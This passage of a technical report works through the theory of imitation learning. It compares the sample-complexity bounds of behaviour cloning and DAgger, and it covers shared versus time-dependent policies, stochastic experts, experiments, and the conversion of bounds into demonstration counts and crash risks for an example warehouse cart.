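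Asking before acting matters even more if the environment never restarts. An interactive learner can fall into the pit in every training run if each new episode starts afresh, but without restarts it can't recover from the first fall. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda study imitation without restarts in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). They present their results as the first formal results for an imitation learner in an environment that does not reset, and they bound the learner's error after finite time instead of only in the limit. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) addresses the related problem of a learner that needs help to avoid disastrous mistakes.

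The number of questions the learner needs depends on how much one answer reveals about other states. Suppose the learner drives a cart that meets one new junction per run, with two branches, and a wrong turn destroys the cart. If the safe branches are independent, earlier answers don't help, and the learner must ask every time. If it guesses at ten junctions instead, the cart's probability of surviving is about 0.1%.

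Now suppose the junctions lie at random points along a straight track, and left is safe up to some unknown point and right is safe beyond it. The cart has to ask only at junctions between the farthest one along the track where it knows left is safe and the first one where it knows right is safe. Everywhere else, every policy that fits the earlier answers takes the same turn. If the safe turn changes halfway along the track, the cart needs about 14 questions in its first 1,000 runs and about 27 in its first million, and it never takes a wrong turn.

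This saving depends on the policy class being realizable. If the safe branch changes at two further points along the track, the cart may treat a junction between them as familiar and drive into the pit without querying the expert.

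## When one policy is shared across all time steps

In the hidden-action family, the expert makes a separate choice at every state and time step, and the H² bound depends on this. Many experts are simpler. For example, a driver who knows the safe branch at a junction takes it at both step 12 and step 80. Most practical learners also use parameter sharing, which means the same parameters determine the policy at every time step, so data from one step help train the policy at the others.

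### The hidden-action family with one action per state

Suppose the designer draws one action for each state and the expert plays it at every step. With 102 states and 100 steps, the unknown part of the table shrinks from 10,000 entries to 100. A demonstration still visits H random states, but every visit to a given state now reveals the same action. The N demonstrations therefore give NH observations of a single column, instead of N observations of each of H columns.

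If the designer keeps the old probability of 1/(N + 1) for each rare state, the bound disappears. With N = 999 and H = 100, the demonstrations contain 99,900 random states, and the chance that a given rare state is missing from all of them is about 10⁻⁴³. To leave some states unseen, the designer has to lower each rare state's probability by a factor of about H, to 1/(NH + 1). The expected missing mass at each step is then about (|S| − 2)/(eNH).

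The earlier proof multiplied the chance of reaching an unrecorded entry by the chance of guessing wrong there. With a shared action, this works only for the first visit to an unrecorded state, because a learner that comes back safely has already guessed right. First visits are enough for the bound, since one wrong guess sends the learner to b for good. When the loss is small, this gives

average suboptimality ≈ (1 − 1/|A|) · (|S| − 2)/(eNH) · H²/2 = (1 − 1/|A|) · (|S| − 2)H/(2eN).

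A longer episode still gives the learner more chances to make a mistake and more reward to lose with each one. But the missing mass is now H times smaller, which cancels one of the two factors of H.

No other tabular environment can restore the second factor of H. Let v be the probability that an expert run visits a given state at least once. The probability that all N demonstrations miss that state and a new expert run visits it is v(1 − v)^N, which is at most 4/(9N). Summing over the states shows that a behaviour-cloning learner meets an unrecorded state in at most a fraction (4/9)|S|/N of runs. It loses at most H points in each such run, so its expected loss is at most (4/9)|S|H/N.

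The table gives the figures, in points out of 100, for 102 states, two actions and 100 steps. The last column uses the exact maximum of v(1 − v)^N instead of 4/(9N).

| Demonstrations | Loss in the family, separate action at each step | Loss in the family, one action per state | Upper bound for cloning a time-independent expert in any environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 55 | 0.92 | 3.8 |
| 9,999 | 8.75 | 0.093 | 0.38 |
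| 99,999 | 0.92 | 0.0093 | 0.038 |

Imitating a time-independent expert from 999 demonstrations is as easy here as imitating a time-dependent expert from 99,999, because each unknown action appears about as often in both datasets.

With a shared policy, the loading-bay family, where the agent never leaves its starting state, is the harder of the two. Its bound of 1.9 points at N = 999 does not change when the expert repeats the same action at every step, because the learner has no information about a bay it has never seen in either case. Sharing the policy therefore removes a factor of H from the bound for the pit family but not from the loading-bay bound, and both now have the rate |S|H/N.

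In an intermediate case, the expert divides the episode into K shifts and changes its policy only between shifts. Applying the same argument to pairs of a state and a shift bounds the loss of behaviour cloning by (4/9)K|S|H/N. This gives the time-independent rate when K = 1 and the tabular bound of order |S|H²/N when K = H. In the hidden-action family with four shifts and 999 demonstrations, the loss is about 3.6 points.

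All of this assumes a finite set of actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives lower bounds for continuous actions that hold even if the demonstrations are arbitrarily long, so the extra observations of the expert in longer demonstrations don't help there.

### Counting runs with a disagreement

The same idea works for policy classes that are not tables. Suppose that Π is a finite class of deterministic policies that includes the expert's policy, and that behaviour cloning returns any policy that matches all the recorded actions. Let R be the reward range, the largest total reward in an episode.

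Consider a policy that would disagree with the expert at least once in a fraction x of the expert's runs. It matches all N demonstrations with probability (1 − x)^N, which is at most e^(−xN). There are at most |Π| such policies, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that matches the data disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction log(|Π|/δ)/N of runs. A run without a disagreement earns what the expert earns, and any other run loses at most R. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

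J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ R · log(|Π|/δ)/N.

With 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the learner makes a mistake in at most 1% of runs and loses at most 1% of R. The horizon H affects these bounds only through R. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, then R = H and the bound on the loss is linear in H.

Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form and explain why the usual analysis gives an extra factor of H. That analysis bounds the error rate per time step by order log(|Π|/δ)/N, then multiplies it by RH. Both parts of the analysis are tight, but in different environments. The error rate reaches its bound when the learner errs at every time step of the affected runs. The factor RH is needed when the learner errs only once in an affected run and then loses all of that run's reward. In both cases, the loss depends on the fraction of runs affected.

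This fraction also avoids the problem of errors that multiply on the learner's own states. Suppose the policy in the three-state example goes the wrong way at the start of one run in ten, and then errs at every later step in the worthless state. Over 100 steps, it averages 0.1 errors per run on the expert's states and 10 on its own, but the chance of at least one disagreement in a run is 10% under both distributions.

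To see why, write out the probability that two policies π and π′ agree throughout a run. It is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of

(starting probability) × (transition probabilities) × (product of π(a | s)) × (product of π′(a | s)).

Exchanging π and π′ leaves every term unchanged, because a policy affects the dynamics only through the action taken, and in these runs both policies take the same action. Foster and colleagues regard this symmetry as perhaps the most critical step of their proof, because it lets them move the analysis from the learner's states to the expert's without adding a factor of H.

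### The logarithmic loss

Neural networks usually output probabilities, so the learner's policy may be stochastic even when the expert is deterministic. Log-loss behaviour cloning chooses the policy in Π that minimises

sum over demonstrations and steps of log(1/π(recorded action | state)).

This is maximum likelihood for whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so the learner can fit the distribution of trajectories without knowing the dynamics.

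Maximum likelihood controls the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q, which is the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/N. Foster and colleagues then prove that the suboptimality is at most 4R times this distance when the expert is deterministic, so that

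J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

The factor 4R can be reduced to R, which makes the bound 2R log(|Π|/δ)/N. To see this, let w be the probability that the learner would take all of the expert's actions along a given expert run. The disagreement probability is the average of 1 − w, and the squared Hellinger distance is the average of 2 − 2√w. The squared Hellinger distance is at least as large as the disagreement probability, because their difference is the average of (1 − √w)².

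Foster and colleagues also argue that the logarithmic loss is more robust to imperfect training. If basic behaviour cloning mispredicts a fraction ε of the recorded actions, it can lose RHε. If log-loss training ends up ε above the best possible loss per demonstration, the extra suboptimality is only of order Rε. But the first ε is a rate per step and the second is a total per demonstration, and mispredicting 0.1% of actions over 100 steps amounts to 0.1 mistakes per demonstration. A better reason to use the logarithmic loss is that it handles stochastic policies and is much easier to minimise in practice.

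For infinite classes, a covering number replaces the number of policies. It counts the policies needed to approximate every member of the class to a precision proportional to 1/H. If a class has d parameters, this precision requirement usually adds only a logarithmic dependence on H. For example, a policy may give an action a probability proportional to exp(φₜ(s, a) · θ), where the features φₜ vary with the time step but the d weights in θ do not. Its suboptimality is then of order Rd/N, up to logarithms. Such a policy can act differently at every step even though it shares its parameters across steps. In richer classes without a fixed number of parameters, the dependence on H can be polynomial.

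In 2021, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues obtained linear dependence on H for deterministic linear policies with shared parameters. The 2024 result extends this to any policy class that contains the expert, but it also requires noise-free demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that with noisy expert feedback, offline imitation can become exponentially harder as the horizon grows.

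### Two policies are enough for H/N

No learner can improve on the linear dependence on H in general, even with only two policies to choose from. The instance behind this bound, sketched at the start of the report, has two states that the agent never leaves:

| State | Starting probability | Expert A plays | Expert B plays | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 − Δ | a | a | 0 |
| Rare | Δ | a | b | 1 for the expert's action, otherwise 0 |

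The bound holds even when the dynamics are known, the learner can query the expert, and the recoverability μ is 1. Each expert is also optimal for its own reward. The learner can distinguish the instances only from an episode that starts in the rare state.

The proof has three steps:

1. At each step in the rare state, a policy's probabilities of erring in the two instances add up to 1. Its two suboptimalities therefore add up to ΔH.
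2. Le Cam's method gives a lower bound of (ΔH/4)(1 − TV) in the form that Foster and colleagues use. A general inequality for adaptive learners gives TV² ≤ 14ΔN.
3. With Δ = 1/(56N), TV is at most 1/2, which gives the earlier bound of H/(448N).

The learner has no influence on the starting states, so we can use the exact calculation for the warehouse, with Δ in place of p, instead of the general inequality. This gives a bound of H/(2e(N + 1)). For 100 demonstrations and 50 steps, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.09 points.

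Behaviour cloning comes within a factor of about two of this. With only two deterministic policies, it errs only if no demonstration shows a disagreement between them. If each demonstration shows one with probability x, the expected loss is at most R · x(1 − x)^N, which is never more than R/(eN). With R = H, this last bound is 0.18 points in the example.

The bound holds even when the learner may ask the expert one question at every step of all N episodes. If only episodes with questions counted, a learner in the two-state instance could watch until an episode started in the rare state, then identify the expert with one question. Foster and colleagues prevent this by using m equally likely starting states that the agent never leaves. One possible expert plays a everywhere, and each of m others plays b in exactly one state. Waiting for a particular state doesn't help, because the expert could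 play b in any of them. A learner that asks questions in at most m/56 episodes on average loses at least H/(8m) in one of the instances. Because the class has m + 1 policies, interaction can improve on log-loss behaviour cloning here by at most a logarithmic factor.

### How log|Π| explains the tabular rates

A time-independent tabular policy chooses one of |A| actions in each of |S| states, so log|Π| = |S| log|A|. A policy that chooses separately at every step has log|Π| = H|S| log|A|. Substituting these into the general bound with R = H gives |S|H log|A|/N and |S|H² log|A|/N, respectively. Both have a factor of H from the reward range, and the second has another because the policy must be learned separately at each step. If the total reward per episode is at most 1, the factor from the reward range disappears, and the loss is linear in H even for the time-dependent policy.

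The general bound has an extra factor of log|A| that doesn't appear when we count unrecorded states directly. With 1,000 actions, that factor is about 6.9, although the rate doesn't depend on the number of actions. So log|Π| doesn't measure difficulty exactly, and Foster and colleagues leave open which measure would give the minimax rate for every policy class.

They also analyse a log-loss version of DAgger. For a deterministic expert, its suboptimality is of order

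μ · (log|Π₁| + … + log|Π_H|)/N

up to a logarithm of H, where Πₜ is the set of rules that the class allows at step t. If each step has its own parameters, the sum equals log|Π|, and DAgger replaces the R in the offline bound with μ. If all steps share parameters, the sum counts the same parameters H times. The table shows the tabular case with R = H:

| Policy | Log-loss behaviour cloning | DAgger with log loss |
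|---|---|---|
| Same action at every step | \|S\|H log\|A\|/N | μ\|S\|H log\|A\|/N |
| Separate action at every step | \|S\|H² log\|A\|/N | μ\|S\|H log\|A\|/N |

With 102 states, two actions, 100 steps, 9,999 episodes and μ = 1, and leaving out constants and the extra logarithm, behaviour cloning's bound is 0.71 points in the first row and 71 in the second. DAgger's bound is 0.71 in both. Sharing the policy therefore closes the gap by improving behaviour cloning's bound, and it leaves DAgger's unchanged.

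### When questioning the expert still helps

The lower bound shows that no interactive algorithm can do better for every policy class. Large gains are still possible in particular problems, and Foster and colleagues give several examples.

One example adds a third state to the two-state instance. A third action, which neither expert ever plays, leads from the common state to the new one, where expert A would play a and expert B would play b. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the expert with one query. It needs order log(1/δ) episodes to succeed with probability 1 − δ, whatever the horizon, while an offline learner still loses order H/N. DAgger does no better than the offline learner, because it only tries actions that some policy in the class would play. The gain therefore comes from deliberate exploration rather than from correcting the learner's own mistakes.

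Their example of an advantage for DAgger itself has two steps and M possible first actions. The expert picks its first action uniformly from a secret half of them, all of which lead to a state where every action earns a reward. The other half lead to a state where only one action earns a reward, and the expert knows which. DAgger can choose its first action at random, reach the second state about half the time, and ask the expert what to do there. An offline learner that must return a policy from the class has to learn the secret half, which takes on the order of M demonstrations.

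This example fails the hand check described earlier in this report. A learner that repeats the first action of a single demonstration always reaches the state where every action is rewarded, so it loses nothing. The lower bound covers only learners that return a policy from the policy class, and this learner's policy is not in the class. Foster and colleagues expect that a more complicated construction would extend the bound to all offline learners, but they do not give one.

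The comparison also depends on how the expert's work is counted. So far, a demonstration and an interactive episode have counted the same, although each may involve H answers. In the two-state instance, an interactive learner needs only one answer per episode, because the expert does the same thing at every step. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures the cost per labelled state and proves that a version of DAgger that queries the expert on one state per round can beat behaviour cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. In its experiments on simulated robots, interactive learners did better than behaviour cloning as long as an interactive label cost only modestly more than an offline one.

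### Stochastic experts

If the expert is stochastic, the disagreement probability is useless. An expert that flips a fair coin at each of 50 steps almost never makes the same choices in two runs, so even a perfect copy would disagree with it. Foster and colleagues instead measure how much the expert's random choices affect its reward:

σ² = sum over steps of E[(V*ₜ(s) − Q*ₜ(s, a))²].

Here V*ₜ(s) is the expert's expected remaining reward in state s, and Q*ₜ(s, a) is its expected remaining reward after choosing action a in that state. A deterministic expert has σ² = 0. In general, σ² is at most the variance of the total reward, which is at most R².

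The proof adds up the differences V* − Q* along a run. The average of this sum over the learner's runs is exactly the learner's suboptimality. Over the expert's runs, the sum has average 0 and variance σ². If the two trajectory distributions are close in Hellinger distance, the averages can differ only by about σ times that distance, plus a smaller term for rare runs with very large sums. The resulting bound is of order

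√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/N) + R log(N) · log(|Π|/δ)/N.

For dense rewards, where R = H, σ can be as large as order H. The first term is then of order H/√N, so getting the loss below a fixed value takes about H² demonstrations, even if log|Π| is small. The number of demonstrations needed to get the loss below a fixed percentage of H doesn't depend on the horizon.

The matching lower bound uses three states. At the start of every block of L steps, the expert chooses track a or track b and stays on that track until the block ends. There are two possible experts, which choose a with probability ½ + Δ and ½ − Δ respectively. The reward is 1 per step on one of the tracks, and the learner doesn't know which. Combining the two experts with the two possible reward functions gives four instances.

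If the learner chooses track a more often than the expert does, it loses H times the difference in frequency when track b has the reward, and gains the same amount when track a has it. To avoid a loss under either reward, the learner has to match the expert's frequency. N demonstrations contain NH/L choices, so the typical error in the estimated frequency is of order √(L/(NH)), and multiplying by H gives a loss of order √(HL/N). Since σ² is at most HL, setting L = σ²/H gives a lower bound of order √(σ²/N) for any σ² between H and H². Every learner, interactive or not, loses at least this much with probability at least 1/8 in one of the four instances.

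For H = 100 and N = 10,000, the typical errors are:

- With one choice per episode (L = 100), the estimated frequency is off by about half a percentage point, which is worth 0.5 points of reward.
- With a new choice at every step (L = 1), the demonstrations contain a million choices, and the error is worth 0.05 points.
- For comparison, the two-policy bound for deterministic experts is about 0.002 points.

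Reducing the loss tenfold also takes a hundred times as many demonstrations for these stochastic experts, but only ten times as many for deterministic ones.

This theorem concerns the probability of a large loss, not the expected loss. A learner that copies the recorded frequency is right on average, so its expected suboptimality is zero in all four instances. This is consistent with Rajaraman and colleagues' result that copying recorded frequencies has an expected loss of order |S|H² log(N)/N in tabular problems. Foster and colleagues believe that such a rate is an artifact of the tabular setting and unlikely to hold for general policy classes.

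*Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that the bound also requires a suboptimal expert. In each of the four instances, the expert would get more reward by always choosing the rewarded track. An optimal expert randomises only between equally good actions, so V* and Q* are equal for every action it plays and σ² is zero. The upper bound then has the rate 1/N again, up to logarithmic factors.

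An expert is also easier to imitate when no single action changes the value much. Let μ̃ be the largest difference in value that one action can make, whether the action is better or worse than the expert's. Then σ² is at most μ̃²H. If μ̃ is constant, the first term of the upper bound is of order √(H log|Π|/N), so the number of demonstrations needed is linear in H. It is not known whether the ordinary recoverability μ would be enough.

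For language models, the variance bound is close to the best possible for each individual expert. Predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, is log-loss behaviour cloning in an environment where the state is the text so far. Foster and colleagues prove that in such environments, every expert with σ² > 0 has an alternative expert that is hard to distinguish from it. Once N is large enough, any offline learner loses on the order of √(σ²/N) with probability at least 1/4 for one of the two experts and one of two opposite rewards.

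If an answer earns 1 when it is correct and 0 otherwise, R = 1 for answers of any length. A teacher model that is right 70% of the time has a σ² of at most 0.21. With 10,000 recorded answers, the √(σ²/N) term in the upper bound is about half a percentage point of accuracy, whether the answers have 10 words or 10,000, leaving out log|Π| and constants. Foster and colleagues expect errors in long texts to come from difficulties in learning the distribution of the text, for example from the architecture, the data or the training procedure. Some researchers have instead suggested that these errors are a fundamental limit of next-token prediction.

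### Experiments with longer horizons

Foster and colleagues tested how the horizon H affects log-loss behaviour cloning in four environments. In each, they recorded N runs of a neural-network expert and trained an imitator with the same architecture from random initial weights. They estimated each policy's reward from N new runs and repeated the procedure for different horizons. They scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 on average at every horizon. With this scaling, the theory for a shared policy predicts that the gap between the expert's and the imitator's average rewards does not grow with H, unless the expert becomes harder to represent.

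| Environment | Task | Expert | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | A simulated figure walks by controlling 6 joints | Small network, trained for 500,000 steps | Little or none |
| BeamRider | An Atari game played from images with 9 actions | Existing convolutional network | Slightly smaller loss |
| Car | A car changes lanes to avoid obstacles | Network trained on 20,000 optimal runs | Slightly larger loss |
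| Dyck | A model closes open brackets of three types in the right order | Small transformer with 6 layers | Larger loss |

The Walker2d and BeamRider experiments used one fixed expert for horizons ranging from 50 to 500 steps. The theory gives only an upper bound, so the improvement in BeamRider at longer horizons doesn't contradict it. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer runs helped because they contain more state-action pairs.

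In the bracket task, the loss grew with the horizon even though the transformer shares its parameters across steps. A longer sequence of brackets needs a more complex expert, which in the theory means a larger log|Π|. The experiments did not measure log|Π| itself, but used a rough proxy for complexity, the logarithm of the product of the norms of the expert's weight matrices. In line with the losses, this proxy rose clearly with the horizon for brackets and much less for the car.

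The experiments also compared training with squared error and with the logarithmic loss. The two worked about equally well in Walker2d and the car task, but squared error failed in BeamRider even with 500 demonstrations, possibly because of a numerical problem. In one Walker2d training run with H = N = 500, the logarithmic loss on held-out expert runs predicted the imitator's reward well. Squared error predicted it less well, and some policies with nearly the same squared error had very different rewards.

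These results show that a long horizon need not hurt behaviour cloning, but they do not test the worst case. The curves could also be flat because mistakes in these tasks are easy to correct. None of the experiments included an interactive learner, so they do not show whether DAgger would have needed fewer episodes.

The theory also doesn't strictly cover Walker2d. The expert there took exact real-valued actions, while the imitator's policy was Gaussian. A Gaussian reproduces an exact number with probability zero, so the disagreement probability is 1 and the bound is vacuous. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* reviews work on continuous control showing that neither counting errors nor the logarithmic loss is enough to imitate a deterministic expert with continuous actions when the dynamics are also deterministic.

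## Turning a bound into a number of demonstrations and a risk of failure

You can apply a bound to a concrete problem by setting it equal to the loss ε you can tolerate and solving for N, the number of demonstrations. An upper bound gives an N that is enough to meet this target, while a lower bound gives an N below which no learner can guarantee meeting it in every environment.

### From a problem to a number of demonstrations

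Suppose a warehouse cart has |S| = 100 states, |A| = 2 actions and runs of H = 100 steps worth up to 1 point each. Its owner tolerates an average loss of 1 point per run and has to settle five things:

1. The setting. With recordings alone, the problem is offline. An accurate simulator puts it in the known-dynamics setting. A slightly inaccurate one may do, because Rajaraman and colleagues show that if Mimic-MD solves its matching problem only approximately, the error simply adds to the loss.
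2. The policy class. The owner needs to know whether the expert's action at a junction can change from step to step, and whether the expert is deterministic. States that the expert never visits don't count towards |S|.
3. The reward range R. One factor of H in the offline rate is really R, so what matters is the tolerated share of R. If the cart earned a single point for finishing, a loss of 0.01 points would require as many demonstrations as a loss of 1 point does here.
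4. Recoverability. This changes the answer only if the learner can question the expert. Offline, the worst case stays the same even when every mistake is easy to undo.
5. The value of N that brings the bound down to ε.

| Setting | Rule for N | N, constants dropped | Does a lower bound match the rate? | N, constants kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | \|S\|H²/ε | 1,000,000 | Yes | 90,000 to 186,000 |
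| Known dynamics | \|S\|H^(3/2)/ε | 100,000 | No | 1,800 to 90,000 |
| Interactive, μ = 1 | μ\|S\|H/ε | 10,000 | Yes | 1,800 to 10,000 |
| Offline, shared deterministic policy | H\|S\| log\|A\|/ε | 7,000 | Yes, apart from log\|A\| | 1,800 to 3,700 |

The first three rows allow a deterministic expert to choose separately at every step. For known dynamics, the lower bound on expected loss gives only |S|H/ε = 10,000, so the number of demonstrations needed, ignoring constants, could be anywhere between 10,000 and 100,000. The last two rows are practically the same, since 7,000 is below 10,000 only because log 2 is about 0.69.

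In the last column, the lower figure comes from the hidden-action or loading-bay family and the upper one from a known algorithm. The offline upper figure uses a constant of 1/e for the missing mass instead of 4/9, an improvement suggested by a reviewer of the 2020 paper. Dropping the constants overstates the offline requirement by a factor of 5 to 11. Figures without constants are useful for comparing settings, but an owner paying for demonstrations needs the constants.

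None of these rows covers a stochastic expert. If its random choices can change the reward by the full 100 points, the variance bound for a shared policy gives about H² log|Π|, or 700,000 demonstrations for a class of the same size.

### A bad state with an extra penalty

The theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so a fall into the pit lowers the total reward by at most H points. A real crash may do far more harm. Suppose the first wrong action in the hidden-action family also incurs a one-off penalty of C points.

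The penalty depends on the chance that a run ends in the pit. As before, a copying learner that has made no mistake so far makes one at the next step with probability g = m(1 − 1/|A|), where m is the missing mass. It therefore falls in at some point with probability

P = 1 − (1 − g)^H ≈ (1 − 1/|A|) · (|S| − 2)H/(eN).

C doesn't appear in this formula. The learner never sees the reward, and even if it knew the penalty, it could do no more than copy the recorded actions and guess elsewhere. With L for the loss without the penalty, the best achievable average loss in the family is therefore

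L + C · P.

| Demonstrations | Runs that end in the pit | Loss, C = 0 | Loss, C = 100 | Loss, C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 2.0% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18% | 0.09 | 0.27 | 18 |

The penalty exceeds the ordinary loss once C is above about H/2 = 50 points. Beyond that, the number of demonstrations needed grows almost in proportion to C. With C = 10,000, reducing the loss to 1 point takes about 18 million demonstrations.

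In any tabular environment with a deterministic expert, a behaviour-cloning learner reaches an unrecorded state in at most a fraction |S|H/(eN) of runs. The penalty therefore adds at most C times that fraction, about twice what it adds here.

### Expected loss and the probability of disaster

The H² in the offline rate combines the chance of a mistake with the loss that follows it. Rajaraman and colleagues noted in 2021 that the chance that the learner has made a mistake by step t is about |S|t/N. The risk of failure in a run therefore grows linearly with the horizon, while the expected loss grows quadratically.

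The same expected loss can also come from rare, large losses or frequent, small ones. In the hidden-action family, an expected loss of 1 point means that about 2% of runs end in the pit and lose about 50 points each. If the cart lost only one point for a wrong action and then carried on as normal, the same expected loss would mean that 63% of runs contain a mistake, but almost none would lose more than five points.

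An owner who fears crashes should therefore limit P rather than the expected loss. In the hidden-action family, keeping crashes to one in 10,000 runs requires about 18 million demonstrations. With a million demonstrations, a single run looks fairly safe, but a fleet making 1,000 runs has an 83% chance of at least one crash.

P averages over possible datasets as well as over runs, so an individual cart may be much safer or more dangerous than the average. Suppose there are 1,000 recordings from the warehouse with one side door, and one run in 1,001 starts at that door. About 18% of trained carts then take the wrong branch whenever they start there, and the other 82% never do.

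For behaviour cloning of a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues also bound the loss that all but a fraction δ of datasets can produce. It is of order

|S|H²/N + √|S| · H² log(H/δ)/N.

With the constants from the proof, a million demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 3.2 points with 99% confidence. The bound on the expected loss for the same number of demonstrations is 0.44 points. By the 99% confidence bound, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point takes about 3.2 million demonstrations.

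### The bound is not a learning curve

As with the single side door, the bound for a larger N comes from a different environment, so an owner who doubles the number of demonstrations in one warehouse should not expect the loss to halve. The table shows what happens in the hidden-action family if each of the 98 rare states keeps a probability of 0.001 instead of becoming rarer as N grows:

| Demonstrations | Missing mass, fixed environment | Missing mass, worst case | Loss, fixed environment | Loss, worst case |
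|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 54 | 54 |
| 4,999 | 0.00066 | 0.0072 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 9,999 | 0.0000044 | 0.0036 | 0.011 | 8.6 |
| 19,999 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0018 | 0.0000005 | 4.4 |

The environments are identical at N = 999. For larger N, the missing mass falls in proportion to 0.999^N in the fixed environment but only as 1/N in the worst case.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about the standard worst-case theory of classification. That theory describes the upper envelope of the learning curves for all possible data sources, and the curve for each source can lie far below it. To observe the worst-case rate, an experimenter would have to measure the error on many sources and keep only the highest at each sample size.

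The bound for a finite class of classifiers uses the earlier counting argument for policies that match every demonstration. If x is the smallest positive error rate in the class, the bound is the size of the class times (1 − x)^n, which falls exponentially in n. But it doesn't show when the error begins to fall. With 2^10,000 policies and x = 0.001, the bound stays above 1 until n reaches about 6.9 million, although the loss in the table is negligible long before that.

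With infinitely many states, a fixed environment can also have a slow learning curve. Bousquet and colleagues give the example of a threshold on a line, like the straight track where left is safe up to an unknown point. Every learning algorithm has a fixed data source for which its error falls no faster than 1/n. For some richer classes, the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

Proving that learning is slow in a single environment therefore requires a different theorem. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) defines such a universal lower bound for revenue maximisation, which requires one distribution on which the learner does badly at infinitely many sample sizes. The hidden-action family supports only the ordinary worst-case bound.

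### What a low imitation error can certify

A cart that makes no mistakes on fresh expert runs may still be dangerous. Suppose one run in 10,000 starts at the side door, where the cart takes the wrong branch. A test on 1,000 expert runs has a 90% chance of including no side-door run, and then the measured error is zero.

After 1,000 runs without a mistake, the owner can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% of runs contain one. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the owner needs about 30,000 runs without a mistake. The test should count runs that contain a mistake, not individual steps.

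Even a reliable estimate applies only while runs start in the same places as often as before. If roadworks close the main track and every run starts at the side door, the same cart fails every time. But if no starting state becomes more than ten times as likely and the dynamics stay the same, the chance of a mistake rises at most tenfold.

In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (2021), Rajaraman and colleagues consider a learner that must also mark the states where it is certain of the expert's action. In a tabular problem, it can mark only states that appear in the demonstrations, so the unmarked share is the missing mass, of order |S|/N. They then study an expert that chooses between two actions using a weighted sum of d features, with feature vectors distributed uniformly over a sphere. An ordinary classifier errs on a share of states of order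 d/N, but the unmarked share is at least of order d^(3/2)/N, up to logarithmic factors.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with d = 100 and 10,000 examples the learner would be wrong in about 1% of states but unsure in about 10%. Knowing where a policy is safe therefore takes more data than making it right in almost every state.

### The objection that large problems always have unseen states

The worst case also poorly predicts how many demonstrations an ordinary task needs. Rajaraman and colleagues call the 2020 environment pathological because even the expert could not return from the bad state, whereas a driver can often correct a mistake. Most practical learners also share parameters across time steps, so the first row of the table rarely applies to them. Foster and colleagues' simulated walking task has continuous states, so the rule |S|H²/ε would give an infinite number of demonstrations,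 yet the loss hardly grew with the horizon.

One NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper by Rajaraman and colleagues found the practical implications of its worst-case results unclear, because in a large state space it will always be possible to find a state that the expert did not visit. In a later comment, the reviewer called the number of states "weakly informative" and asked for worst cases over a bounded amount of the kind of change likely to occur in practice. The reviewer saw recovery from unseen situations as the real issue and found the results for known dynamics much more informative.

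The lower bound depends on how often the expert reaches unseen states and how much reward a mistake there loses, not merely on whether such states exist. Suppose a warehouse has a million junctions, but 50 of them account for 99.99% of visits at every step. After 10,000 demonstrations, nearly all the junctions are unrecorded, yet the expected missing mass is at most about 0.2%. In the hidden-action family, the expert reaches unseen states often enough to matter and a learner can't recover from a mistake there. The theorem shows how much any learner must then lose.

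The bound also shows which assumptions have to change for fewer demonstrations to be enough. For example, when the expert's policy can differ from step to step, DAgger needs less data than behaviour cloning if it is easy to recover from a mistake, as in the 2021 paper on interaction.

The complaint about |S| is harder to answer within the tabular setting. A cart that reads its position from a camera has far too many states for the formula to be useful, and the tabular setting treats two nearly identical images as unrelated states. If the expert's choices depend on d known features, Rajaraman and colleagues replace |S| with d. With 20 features, a horizon of 100 and a tolerated loss of 1 point, the rule gives 200,000 demonstrations with separate weights at each step and 2,000 with shared weights, ignoring constants and logarithms. These numbers don't depend on the number of states, but they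 hold only if the chosen features determine what the expert does.

These results leave open the request for bounded changes, because the tenfold limit above covers only a change in where runs start. If the floor becomes slippery and the same turn leads somewhere new, the expert's old recordings may no longer show the right action, even at junctions the expert visited thousands of times.
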